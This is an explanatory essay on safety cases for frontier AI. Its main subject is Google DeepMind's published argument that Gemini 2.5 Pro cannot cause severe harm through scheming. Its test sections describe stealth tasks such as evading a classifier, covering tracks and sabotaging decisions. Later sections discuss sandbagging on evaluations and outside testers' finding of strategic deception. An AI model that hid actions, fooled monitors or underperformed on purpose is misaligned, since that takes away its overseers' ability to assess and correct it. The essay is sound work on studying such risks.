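# Publishing safety cases for frontier AI: system models, hazard logs, criticality analyses and validity conditions

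## What a safety case is and why a developer would publish one

A safety case is a document in which the people responsible for a system argue, step by step and from evidence, that it is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Operators of nuclear plants, oil platforms and railways in the United Kingdom have written safety cases for decades, mostly for regulators who can stop them from operating. Since 2024, researchers and companies have been adapting the practice to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. A developer typically writes the case before a major decision, such as releasing a model or giving its own staff access. Someone who did not write the case then looks for faults in it, and the case goes to whoever makes the decision.

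### The parts of a case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts: objective, argument, evidence and scope. The objective is what has to be true for the system to count as safe enough. It may be a numerical limit. In the paper's illustrative example, risk becomes unacceptable at a one-in-ten-million chance per year of an event that kills a thousand people or more. The objective may also be a comparison, such as a self-driving car being at least as safe as a human driver. Evidence is anything observable that helps show whether the system meets the objective, such as test results, expert surveys and records of how a company handles incidents. The argument explains why that evidence is enough to show that the system meets the objective. The scope is the set of conditions under which the safety case holds, including the version of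 the system, who can use it, which safeguards are running and for how long.

Here is a very small case for an invented company whose engineers use an AI coding agent, a model that writes and changes software with little supervision:

- Claim: In its current version and with its current permissions, the agent poses no unacceptable risk of taking down the company's live service.
- Argument: The agent can take the service down only by changing the live code, and no change goes live until an engineer approves it.
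- Evidence: The permission settings, and the results of an exercise in which staff tried and failed to get an unapproved change through.

The first line contains both the objective and the scope. In a real safety case, the company would have to define "unacceptable" and list the permissions, and the argument would be much longer.

Longer cases are structured as a tree. At the top is the main claim, which the whole case is meant to establish. Below it are subclaims that should together make it true, and below those are more subclaims, until each branch ends in evidence. The second line of the invented example combines two subclaims. The first, that the agent can bring the service down only by changing the live code, is questionable, because the agent might also delete a database or use up the computing power that the service needs. An argument that works through a list of dangers can fail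 if the list leaves one out, so *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) calls for separate evidence that any such list is complete.

The worry about the database is a defeater, meaning a specific reason to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence in the case. Bloomfield and Rushby borrow two kinds from philosophy. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think the evidence is too weak to support its claim, such as staff having run their exercise on last year's version of the agent. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a log of an unapproved change that did go live. The writer can respond by showing that the doubt is mistaken, or by changing the system or the case until the doubt no longer applies. Some doubt always remains, and the writer should examine it and consciously decide to accept it.

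Buhl and colleagues adopt four lines of argument for frontier AI from work Joshua Clymer and colleagues published earlier in 2024. A developer can argue that the model is not capable of serious harm (inability), that safeguards would stop it (control), that it reliably does no harm even where it could (trustworthiness), or that other AI systems have checked it (deference). Inability has the best-established tests, but it will probably be the first argument to stop working, because it no longer holds once a model becomes capable enough. Google DeepMind's published case on scheming (an AI covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend) is an inability argument.

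### Two notations and a method

Writers usually draw the tree in one of two notations. In Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), each claim connects to the boxes below it through an "argument", a short statement of why those boxes justify the claim. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), the claims are "goals", the steps between them are "strategies" and the evidence items are "solutions". GSN is common in defence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) cites a 2014 finding that three-quarters of UK military aircraft had a safety case written in GSN. "Argument" means a single link in CAE but often means the whole tree elsewhere, which causes some confusion.

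Neither notation corrects bad reasoning. Haddon-Cave, the judge who investigated the 2006 loss of an RAF Nimrod aircraft and the fourteen people aboard, concluded that military safety cases had become mere paperwork. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), he recalls GSN drawings yards long and warns of "a false comfort in complexity".

Assurance 2.0 is a stricter method for building and examining a case, and its authors draw their trees in the CAE style. They ask that each step be deductive wherever possible, so that the subclaims, if true, guarantee the claim above them, and that the writer mark any step that falls short. They also want a documented search for defeaters, on the model of an engineer's search for hazards. And evidence has to do more than fit the claim. It has to be likelier if the claim is true than if it is false. One measure they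 describe is

(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c))

where P(e | c) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim holds, and P(e | not c) the probability of seeing it if the claim fails. Suppose a safety test would come back clean 95 percent of the time for a safe system and 60 percent of the time for an unsafe one. The measure is then about 0.23 on a scale that runs from −1 to 1, so a clean result says much less than it first appears to. Bloomfield and Rushby do not generally recommend putting in actual numbers. They think rough judgements of low, medium and high already do most of the good.

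### From Windscale to frontier AI

*Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016), a review of practice in six UK industries, traces the duty to produce a safety case to the 1957 fire at the Windscale nuclear site. In its account, the fire led to the Nuclear Installations Act of 1959, which Parliament revised in 1965, and with it to a licensing scheme and the safety case duty. The duty is usually dated to 1965. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's licence conditions still require an operator to have an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety, and to review it periodically.

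Accidents drove much of the later adoption of safety cases. After the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988, Lord Cullen's public inquiry led to a safety case requirement for the offshore industry. The railways became subject to a similar requirement in 1994, during privatisation, and the Ministry of Defence made safety cases part of its equipment standard in 1996. Civil aviation adopted them for ground-based systems, but not for certifying aircraft. In health care, they have been used for infusion pumps and hospital software. The Health Foundation, a British charity, listed "making the implicit explicit" among their benefits.

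These dates reflect a change in how regulators work. Regulators used to prescribe designs and procedures, and operators showed that they had complied. With a safety case, the regulator sets a goal and the operator has to show, by whatever means suit its system, that it has met that goal. This appeals to people who work on frontier AI, where nobody is confident which rules would be right. Industries adopted safety cases because writing the reasoning down seemed clearly better, but Sujan and colleagues found no empirical evidence that regulation with safety cases works better than regulation without them. Airliners, for example, have extremely low accident rates without using safety cases.

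Safety cases reached frontier AI in 2024, with papers by Clymer's group and by Buhl and colleagues. The UK's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, started a research programme on them the same year, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included them in their safety policies. Feakins and colleagues, who come from the older engineering field, think that AI researchers adopted the name but omitted much of the practice. Engineers start a safety case at the design stage and maintain it until the system retires, whereas the AI versions mostly start from a finished model and argue from tests that it is safe to release. Feakins and colleagues point out that an aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions its engineers made over years, and that a test flight without a crash is only a small part of showing that. The criticism seems fair of most published sketches, but less so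 of Buhl and colleagues, who describe a case that grows with the system and is revised after release.

### System cards and safety frameworks

AI developers already publish system cards, which readers may mistake for safety cases. In a system card, a developer reports a new model's test results and the safeguards around it. The card can include the model's score on a hacking test without explaining why a model with that score is safe to release. A safety case has to include that explanation. Buhl and colleagues write that a safety case is "not just a collection of decision-relevant information", though they add that system cards arguably already make implicit inability arguments, which hold that a model lacks the capabilities to cause serious harm.

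A safety framework is a company's general policy for all its frontier models, whereas a safety case concerns one system. The framework sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for, what level of each would call for stronger protection, and what that protection might be. In a safety case, the developer can argue that its new model stays below every threshold in the framework and is therefore safe to deploy. But this alone shows only that the company followed its own rules, so the developer also has to show that a model below those thresholds poses an acceptable risk, which is harder.

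### The argument and the records behind it

In established safety engineering, the argument in a safety case depends on a good deal of other work. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) sets out what a developer of frontier AI should supply along with its argument. Four of the items matter most here. A system model describes what the developer is vouching for (the AI model alone, or the model with its tools, memory, monitors and human overseers) and the setting it works in. A hazard log is a maintained record of each hazard, a state of the system that can lead to harm, with its causes, consequences, severity, controls and remaining risk. A criticality analysis is a judgement of how much depends on the system not failing, based on how severe the harm could be, how exposed people and other systems are to it, and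 whether anyone could control it once it began. Validity conditions are the stated limits, such as a model version, a deployment, a capability level or a date, outside which the case no longer holds.

If a developer publishes an argument without any of these, readers can still check its logic and question its tests. But they can't tell whether the developer looked for other routes to harm, because that search is recorded in the hazard log, or whether the evidence is in proportion to the stakes. The three-line argument for the invented coding agent, for example, looks sound but doesn't list everything else the agent can access.

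A developer can publish the records without producing a thousand-page document. Haddon-Cave recounts that Lord Cullen, in a later inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, thought it enough for a safety case to refer to the methods and to where the details can be found. For a public case, this works only if someone independent can read the material it refers to.

### Who reads a public case

An outside reviewer reads a safety case to find flaws in it. The reviewer needs the exact claim, the version of the system, the design of the tests and the reasons for their pass marks, along with the defeaters the developer already knows about and the parts it trusts least. The reviewer also needs to know what decision the case supports. Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used its case to decide on a deployment or had written it as research, and the two require very different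 standards of proof. When a developer leaves such things out, reviewers have to supply their own, as Barrett and colleagues did when they defined severe harm and rated criticality themselves.

A regulator has to judge whether the developer has done enough, and needs an objective it can compare with the law. It also needs to know who accepts the residual risk, the risk left after all controls are in place. This is one reason to prefer Barrett and colleagues' advice that a company sign its safety case as an organisation and not through named employees. Buhl and colleagues see other uses for a regulator, such as learning about current practice before writing rules, or judging after an accident whether a developer was negligent. A regulator could ask for a confidential copy, but publication lets everyone else see what the regulator accepted. This matters because many sectors have only vague criteria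 for accepting safety cases, and some regulators lack the staff to review them well.

A customer who builds a product on the model needs to know how much safety work is left to do. A firm making a tool for hospitals, for example, needs to know which uses the developer excluded, which safeguards the developer assumed would be running, and what changes would void the case. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* that a provider may update its model without notice, so the customer cannot freeze the system it has just assured. UK defence has long kept separate safety cases for a piece of equipment and for the operation that uses it. A model developer could similarly write a component safety case, which covers only the model and is written so that customers can use it in their own safety cases.

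### Why publish

Safety cases in other industries are usually confidential, so a developer that publishes one goes beyond the tradition it borrows from. In nuclear power, though, a regulator assesses the confidential case against detailed published principles, and frontier AI has few settled standards of that sort. A developer that wants to release its model is also badly placed to spot flaws in its own argument for doing so. Publication opens that argument to reviewers the company did not choose. Barrett and colleagues, who had little contact with Google DeepMind, could review its safety case only because it was public, and they found problems that affect how far anyone should rely on it. Other researchers can also test whether the same reasoning holds for a different model or a later version. However, some details are too sensitive to publish, and Barrett and colleagues worry that public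 criticism will discourage companies from publishing again. The methods are also immature. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues wrote in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, a post for the AI Security Institute, that nobody could yet produce a full and correct safety case for a frontier system. That is a good reason not to base a high-stakes decision on one, but it doesn't justify keeping the attempts private, because outsiders need to see the mistakes to correct them.

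## Google DeepMind's published case on scheming

In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (May 2025), Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind present a safety case covering a single risk. They argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro, then the company's most advanced model, lacks the skill to cause severe harm by scheming, even if it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend. Inability arguments like this one are attractive because proving a model trustworthy is much harder.

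The argument depends on two skills a model would need for scheming. Stealth is the ability to get around basic oversight. Situational awareness is the model's ability to work out relevant facts about its own deployment, such as which restrictions apply, and to use them. Google DeepMind considers three ways a scheming model could eventually cause severe harm: sabotaging code, sabotaging research, and steering people towards bad decisions. The setting is "internal deployment", in which the company's staff use the model.

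### The argument as a tree

The paper includes a diagram of the argument. The outline below condenses its wording and uses the numbering from Barrett and colleagues' review.

- **1.** Model X, used in deployment Y, could not do severe harm even if its aims were misaligned.
  - **1.1** To do severe harm there, a misaligned AI needs both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness.
    - **1.1.1** It needs top human-level stealth.
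      - **1.1.1.1** An AI needs at least as much stealth as a human to get past the same oversight.
      - **1.1.1.2** Humans under default oversight cannot do severe harm.
      - **1.1.1.3** Oversight of AIs is at least as strong as oversight of humans.
    - **1.1.2** It needs basic situational awareness.
  - **1.2** The model lacks top human-level stealth, or it lacks sufficient situational awareness.
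    - **1.2.1** It lacks top human-level stealth.
      - **1.2.1.1** The stealth tests reflect the ability that real scheming would take.
      - **1.2.1.2** The model does worse than humans on them.
    - **1.2.2** It lacks sufficient situational awareness.
      - **1.2.2.1** A model that fails the awareness tests lacks basic situational awareness.
      - **1.2.2.2** The model fails them.

The authors label the support for 1.1.1.2 "threat modelling and examples" and the support for 1.1.2 expert consensus. Test results support 1.2.

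The conclusion that the model could not do severe harm follows from Claims 1.1 and 1.2. Claim 1.1 is that a model could do severe harm only if it had both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness. Claim 1.2 is that the model lacks at least one of these. Anyone who accepts both claims has to accept the conclusion, which is what Bloomfield and Rushby ask of a good step. The design also saves work, because the developer only has to show that the model falls short on one of the two skills.

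The argument is valid only if its terms mean the same thing in each claim. Claim 1.1 refers to "basic" situational awareness and claim 1.2 to "sufficient" situational awareness, and the paper defines neither precisely. A more serious problem is that claim 1.1 is about a deployed AI, with whatever tools, memory and instructions its users give it, while the evidence for claim 1.2 comes mainly from testing a model. If the deployment supplies information that the model couldn't have found itself, the deployed system may have enough situational awareness to do harm even though the model failed every test.

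The top claim is also broader than the reasoning below it. The paper mostly discusses severe harm through scheming, but the claim in the diagram rules out severe harm of any sort, so a misaligned model that caused such harm openly would refute it. The diagram's wording, "could not", is also stronger than the abstract's "almost certainly incapable".

The difference between those two phrases matters when doubts are combined. Someone who is 90 percent sure of 1.1 and 90 percent sure of 1.2 can count on only an 80 percent chance that both are true, unless they know how the two doubts are related. Because of the "or" in 1.2, that claim loses its support only if the stealth result and the awareness result are both wrong. If each had an independent 10 percent chance of being wrong, the chance of both being wrong would be only 1 percent. But the two aren't independent, because a model that deliberately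 underperforms on tests (known as sandbagging) could do so on both sets at once.

Claim 1.1.1 also makes the safety case depend on human oversight, so it is not a pure inability argument. The claim assumes that people will watch the AI about as well as they watch each other, and this determines how much stealth the AI would need. If people watch it less well, it needs less stealth, and the test results no longer support the case.

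### The tests and the scores

The paper introduces five stealth tests and eleven tests of situational awareness. In each stealth test, the model is given a devious objective and has to achieve it without arousing suspicion. In Strategic Rule Breaking, the model works in customer support and can close more tickets by ignoring company rules, but it loses points if a spot check catches it. Cover Your Tracks tests whether the model can complete and conceal a forbidden action. Classifier Evasion tests whether it can get prohibited content past an automated monitor, and Decision Sabotage tests whether it can influence a person's decision unnoticed. The fifth test is Oversight Pattern.

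By Barrett and colleagues' count, nine of the eleven awareness tests require the model to notice that its own settings prevent it from completing a task, and then to change those settings. For example, the settings may limit how much it can write at once when the task calls for something longer. The other two tests involve a broken tool and information in log files. Because most of the tests are so similar, they provide less evidence than eleven different ones would.

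For stealth, the researchers compare the model's score with people's scores on the same tasks. They had very few human participants and advise taking the human baselines "with a pinch of salt". For awareness, the model has to reach a minimum success rate. The researchers call their thresholds "somewhat arbitrary".

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), in the version of 9 May, reports that the model solved two of the five stealth tests and two of the eleven awareness tests. Its success rate was about 45 percent on Decision Sabotage and about 35 percent on Oversight Pattern, similar to human performance, and low on the other three stealth tests. In 50 attempts at each awareness test, it never succeeded on eight of them and succeeded at least once on the other three. Its best result was 46 percent, on a test that required it to give itself access to more tools. Since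 it got credit for only two of those three tests, a 46 percent success rate was evidently enough to pass but an occasional success was not.

Fifty attempts is a small sample for a claim about what a model cannot do. If the attempts are independent, zero successes out of 50 is compatible, at the 95 percent confidence level, with a true success rate of up to about 6 percent. A model that a company's staff use thousands of times a day would get many chances at that rate. How much this matters depends on whether failed attempts are noticed. A model's failed attempt may look like an ordinary bug, so the model might not be stopped the way an employee caught sabotaging code would be.

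The stealth scores raise another problem for the case. Decision sabotage is one of the paper's three routes to severe harm, and Gemini did about as well as people on the test named after it. It is reasonable to reply that matching a few ordinary participants is far from top human level, and that Decision Sabotage may measure persuasion more than stealth. But if the test mainly measures persuasion, it provides little evidence about stealth whatever the result, so the case rests mostly on the model's failures at concealment and at evading a monitor.

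The card covers two versions of the model. The company ran the stealth and awareness tests only on the experimental version of 25 March, and inferred from those results that the preview version of 6 May was unlikely to reach a dangerous level.

### The doubts the authors raise themselves

Barrett and colleagues' list of defeaters marks ten that Phuong and colleagues had already raised. Five of these concern human oversight:

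- An AI might be so good at something else, such as coding or hacking, that it could do harm in ways its overseers don't understand.
- It might act too fast for them.
- It might have many more opportunities than any employee, and so need less stealth for one of them to succeed.
- Oversight of AIs may be weaker than oversight of people, especially if reviewers have to get through large volumes of AI-written code.
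- Commercial pressure may discourage the developer from watching its AIs as closely as its staff.

The other five concern the tests. The stealth tests may be too hard or too specific, and it is unclear whether their results carry over to code or research sabotage, which happen in very different settings. If a test is harder than the real task, a model could fail the test but still manage the task. The awareness tests may have the same problem. The human baselines are few and noisy. On both sets of tests, the model may be more capable than its scores suggest because it was sandbagging, recognised that it was being tested, or would have performed better with better scaffolding (the software that gives a model tools and organises its work).

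The authors regard these doubts as important but expect the case to hold for the near future, which they put at four months for the model's immediate successors. They don't estimate how much risk the doubts leave or explain why that risk is acceptable. Their candour is still useful because it shows anyone repeating the exercise where to start. The doubts about oversight look the easiest to reduce, since the company knows how its engineers review AI-written code and how often that review catches mistakes, and could publish the figures. Nobody has a comparably simple way to reduce the doubts about sandbagging.

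### What came with the argument, and what did not

Google DeepMind published the paper and its diagram and open-sourced the tests, so other researchers can run them on other models. This is much more than most developers have offered in support of a release.

The publication omits the records that safety engineers would expect behind the argument. It has no system model, so readers can't tell whether "AI model X" means Gemini alone or Gemini with its tools, memory and monitors. They also can't tell whether "internal deployment" means use within Google DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The three sabotage routes partly serve as a hazard log, but the publication describes them in prose, without severity ratings or an argument that the list is complete. It also lacks a criticality analysis and a figure for residual risk. Google DeepMind may have some of these documents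 internally.

### Its unclear part in the release

The dates partly explain why Barrett and colleagues couldn't tell whether the case had played a part in the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The experimental version came out in March 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that the model still had no model card. The paper followed in May. In the card of 9 May, Google DeepMind says its confidence in Gemini 2.5 comes from tests on the previous generation, Gemini 2.0, but adds that it has since improved the stealth and awareness tests so much that the two sets of results aren't comparable. The scores in the card also come from newer versions of the tests than the company first used on Gemini 2.5. These scores almost certainly came too late for the March release, although earlier versions of the tests may have informed it.

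The card cites the paper as the source of the tests but doesn't mention a safety case. It says that the company's Responsibility and Safety Council made the release decisions, and that the model reached none of the "critical capability levels" in the company's safety framework, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without extra protection.

The *Frontier Safety Framework* doesn't settle the question either. Under the version in force at the time, which Google DeepMind (2025) announced in February, a governance body had to approve a safety case before general release, but only for models with critical capabilities. The company assessed that Gemini 2.5 Pro had none. In the next version, from September 2025, the misalignment levels were exploratory, "intended for illustration only", and had no explicit criteria for accepting risk. The paper also argues about internal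 use, whereas the March decision was about release to the public.

The most likely explanation is that the company used some version of the tests in its routine check against its thresholds, and that the argument around them was research. If so, the paper should have stated this plainly, because its top claim reads like a justification for deployment.

### Later Gemini models

Google DeepMind went on using the tests. The scores have changed little:

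| Model | Report date | Stealth tests solved | Awareness tests solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | May 2025 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | August 2025 | 1 of 4, plus one assumed | 3 of 11 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 11 |

The *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) covers four stealth tests rather than five because Google DeepMind left out one that earlier models could already solve and assumed that Deep Think would solve it too. The total of "one of four" does not show Deep Think's progress within the remaining tests. It matched human performance on Strategic Rule Breaking and approached it on Cover Your Tracks, which Barrett and colleagues consider one of the two most informative stealth tests.

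The same card mentions a different safety case, about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind could not rule out that Deep Think had reached the company's critical level for helping people with few resources to build such weapons. It added safeguards, tried to break them, and used the results in an internal safety case, which the Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed before launch. This case's role in the launch decision is clear, while the scheming case's role in any decision is not, but only the scheming case is public. The card describes the weapons safeguards in general terms, and the company withholds the details of its threat models to prevent misuse.

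Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) restates and applies the scheming argument. Outside testers had found that Gemini 3 Pro showed a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. The company's experts accepted that this could affect users, but judged severe harm very unlikely because the model lacked the necessary stealth and situational awareness. This is how an inability argument is meant to work, but it makes the conclusion depend heavily on the test results. The company ran these tests on an earlier, similar version of the model, and the report gives the number of stealth tests as five in one place and four in another.

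On Oversight Pattern, Gemini 3 Pro scored much lower than the 2.5 models, which is hard to interpret because it is more capable overall. The drop may reflect a real weakness or a quirk of the test, or the model may have held back, which is one of the doubts the authors had listed. The report doesn't explain the drop. It does give other evidence on research sabotage, where the stealth tests are weakest. Outside testers found Gemini 3 Pro better at sabotaging AI research than earlier Gemini models but inconsistent on complex, multi-step sabotage. They thought it unlikely that the model could cause a catastrophe that way on its own.

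### The current framework

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1 of 17 April, defines a safety case as "an assessable argument" that the company has reduced the severe risks linked to a model's critical capabilities to an acceptable level. A footnote to the definition refers to the 2025 scheming paper, but the framework wouldn't require a case like that one. It now treats stealth and situational awareness as a "tracked" capability level, a lower tier for significant but not severe harm. Models at this level get periodic assessments of their residual risk. A safety case is required only at a critical level, which for misalignment means a model that substantially speeds up AI research or can automate it.

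The framework treats a model that reaches none of its levels as acceptable by default, because such a model shouldn't be capable of contributing much to serious harm. So it requires no written case when an inability argument would work best. It requires one only once the model has the dangerous capability, when the developer has to argue from safeguards and from how the model tends to behave. The scheming paper is therefore a limited guide to what Google DeepMind's next safety case on misalignment would contain.

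The April version makes some progress on internal use. It defines "high-risk internal deployments" as those where staff use a model for work that could enable severe harm, such as building security infrastructure or automating AI research. Once a model reaches the relevant level, such deployments can go ahead only after a governance body accepts the residual risk. The framework doesn't say who sits on that body.

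The framework makes few commitments on disclosure. If a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety, the company "aims" to share relevant information with governments, which may include test results and plans for safeguards. It may also inform other organisations. The framework does not commit the company to publishing a safety case or showing one to independent reviewers. A newsletter article, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, judges the new version an improvement overall but notes that it still relies on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

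In a model card of 26 August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash had reached no tracked or critical level, including the level for stealth and situational awareness, so more than a year after the paper the company was still relying on its models' inability to scheme. Google DeepMind's frontier safety page, which lists the framework's versions up to April 2026, links to one full safety report, for Gemini 3 Pro, and to no separate safety cases. The framework still cited the 2025 paper as its example.

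## Stating the claim and modelling the system

Before writing the argument, a developer should write down which decision the case supports, how much harm it rules out and what system it covers. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett and colleagues reviewed Google DeepMind's case and had to fill in some of these points themselves.

### The decision

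The author should begin by naming the decision and the person who will make it. A case written as research can leave serious doubts open, but one that supports a deployment can do so only if someone with the authority has accepted the remaining risk. The reviewers listed fourteen purposes Google DeepMind might have had, including supporting a deployment, offering a template to others and heading off regulation. They then judged the case by the standards for a deployment decision, which are too strict if it was only research.

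Goemans, Buhl and colleagues wrote the template in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) for deployment decisions, but they expect safety cases for more capable systems to help with other decisions too, such as whether to start or continue a training run.

The decision may also change during drafting. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) drafted a safety case for RobotCorp, a fictional company whose robots work alongside people. They first considered whether to deploy Gemini 2.5 for general use in the company. The team hoped to build on Google DeepMind's case but had doubts about it that they could not resolve, so they narrowed the decision to a coding agent for the product developers. They still lacked evidence that their new safeguards would work, so they changed the decision again,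 to whether RobotCorp should invest in those safeguards and gather evidence for a later deployment decision. Other companies that can't yet justify a deployment could do the same, but any such case they publish must state plainly that it does not justify deployment.

### The claim

Lee and colleagues describe a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of a particular object. "The model is safe" doesn't meet this definition, because readers can't tell which model it refers to or what would make it false. Goemans and colleagues note that claims near the top of the tree tend to be vague and become more specific further down. Their example starts with the claim that an AI system can't help cyberattackers and ends with its score on a named set of tests. But vagueness is most harmful in the top-level claim, because that is the one the decision-maker relies on and most readers remember.

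Google DeepMind's top-level claim was that a misaligned "model X" could not do severe harm in "deployment Y". To make this claim more precise, an author would replace the letters with a model version and a description of who uses the model for what. The author would also replace "could not" with a statement of likelihood, since no test can show that such harm is impossible.

The author would then have to decide whether the claim covers all severe harm or only harm through scheming. The reviewers understood that Google DeepMind chose the broad wording deliberately, assuming that human oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. If the broad wording is intended, the case needs a full argument about oversight. Otherwise the claim should mention scheming. The reviewers also couldn't tell whether the case covered honest mistakes by the model, or a person misusing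 a model that was itself scheming. The author should list any such exclusions next to the claim.

One possible result is:

> Until a stated date, when Google DeepMind's engineers use the 6 May preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro in a named coding tool with a named set of permissions, scheming by the model is very unlikely to cause a single incident with more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

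This is clumsier than the original, but a reader would know what evidence could count against it.

### How much harm counts as severe

The figures in that version come from the reviewers, because the scheming paper doesn't define severe harm. In a separate 2025 paper, Google DeepMind researchers described it as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". They excluded a self-driving car crash, included the permanent destruction of humanity, and left society to set the threshold between the two. A company can reasonably not want to set that threshold alone, but until society agrees on one, the company must state which threshold it used so that others can check its claim.

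The reviewers defined severe harm as a single incident causing more than $1 billion in losses, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties. They drew on New York's RAISE Act, a law on frontier AI, and a scale of harm from the UK's National Protective Security Authority. By their account, the Act sets its threshold at more than 50 deaths or severe injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The severe level on the UK scale is billions of pounds in economic damage, 101 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties. The upper limit of 1,000 deaths makes sense on that scale because there is a higher level above it, but it would be a mistake in a safety case, where read literally it would exclude an incident that killed 5,000 people. The wording in the reviewers' appendix, "greater than 100 fatalities", is better.

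An author can test a draft definition of severe harm on past accidents. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone, so it counts as severe. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code and lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The reviewers cite both as examples of severe harm under ordinary oversight, but Knight Capital's loss falls below their threshold, so either the threshold is too high or the example doesn't support their point.

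Because the threshold for a severe failure applies to losses "in a single incident", a thousand separate failures costing $2 million each would add up to $2 billion without any of them counting as severe. Copies of one model can all make the same error, so the author should specify whether failures with a common cause count as one incident.

The right threshold also depends on who would suffer the harm. RobotCorp wanted to keep losses from the agent's code below $10 million, a hundredth of the reviewers' figure, and to keep the risk of injury to its own and its customers' employees very low. A safety case that rules out only billion-dollar losses is of little use to such a company.

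Likelihood is harder to quantify. The RobotCorp team set a target of 1 in 10,000, then listed it among their open doubts because nobody had derived it. Goemans and colleagues avoid numerical risk thresholds because nobody can yet evaluate them reliably and they would suggest more rigour than exists. That is a good reason to express likelihood in words when there is no better option, but the author can still define the harm in numbers.

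### Where to draw the boundary

Once the claim is clear, the author needs a model of the system it refers to. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) adopts the UK defence standard's definition of a safety case, which refers to "a specific application in a specific operating environment". The paper argues that a general-purpose model can't produce harm on its own, because harm also requires a setting and someone or something to act on the model's output. It therefore separates the safety argument for the model from the argument for the system around it.

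The author has three main options for the boundary, and each allows the evidence to show something different:

- With the model alone inside the boundary, tests can show what it can and can't do. The result is useful to anyone who deploys the model, but only if it holds whatever tools and information they add. The author can't appeal to monitors or human reviewers.
- With the model's tools and memory inside as well, the author has to test the agent as the company has configured it. Those tests can show what the agent does in that set-up, but not whether anyone would stop it.
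- With monitors and people also inside, the author can argue about actual harm, using evidence such as how often reviewers catch bad changes. This is the most informative option and the most work, and the result holds only for that organisation. A customer who buys the model doesn't get the developer's reviewers with it.

Google DeepMind's case mixed these options by testing the model and assuming the oversight.

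The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) recommends including in the system the parts that its designers have some control over. The designers of a nuclear plant, for example, can control whether it releases radioactive material, but not which way the wind blows. RobotCorp's boundary included the agent and its permissions, the monitoring of its code, and changes to the robots that would limit the damage from bad code. It excluded the Gemini model as supplied, the internet and the law, so RobotCorp vouched only for its own configuration. By the same rule, a frontier developer whose own staff use its model can leave out very little, because it controls the model, the tools, the monitors and the working practices.

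Widening the system boundary can make a hopeless safety case feasible, as it did for RobotCorp, because the author can count more safeguards. But every safeguard inside the boundary needs its own evidence.

*The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) argues that current practice makes "the model secure, not the system safe", because companies and lawmakers treat the model as the sole author of any failure. This criticism fits a safety case built on model tests, but not the whole field. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a growing reliance on monitors, controls and guardrails outside the model.

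### The eleven components

Google DeepMind published no system model, so the reviewers drew one themselves. It has eleven components in four layers.

The human layer contains the person who sets the task and the person who reviews the work or intervenes. The reviewers advise distinguishing three human roles: deciding what the system should do, examining its output or alerts, and blocking actions or shutting the system down. Their own model puts the last two in one component. A company that gives those two roles to different people should model them separately, because the person who spots a problem may have no power to stop it.

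The orchestration layer is the software that turns a model into an agent. An orchestrator runs the task step by step, another component assembles the prompt from instructions, files and search results, and a memory stores information for later use. Together, these components can make up for abilities the model lacks. For example, a prompt may reveal details of the deployment, and memory lets the model accumulate information over many sessions. The orchestrator can also link file reads, requests to other software and changes to settings into a harmful sequence in which no single step alerts a monitor.

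The inference layer contains only the language model. The control and execution layer has the remaining five components:

- the access policy, which determines what the agent may touch
- the tool gateway, through which the agent runs code and uses other software
- the safety monitors
- the logs
- the procedure for escalating and responding to incidents

The reviewers also want notes on where knowledge of the deployment may be stored, where goals come from and where planning happens. An author can supply these without knowing how the model works internally. For instance, a plan may come from the model, from the orchestrator's fixed steps or from an engineer's instructions.

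The reviewers say Google DeepMind's tests covered only the language model, one of the system's eleven components. That is slightly too harsh, because by their own description the awareness tests ran the model as an agent on a Linux computer with access to its configuration files. But the test set-up is not the same as the software, memory and permissions that staff would use, so the scores don't show what the model could do with those, or whether the monitors and reviewers overseeing it would catch it.

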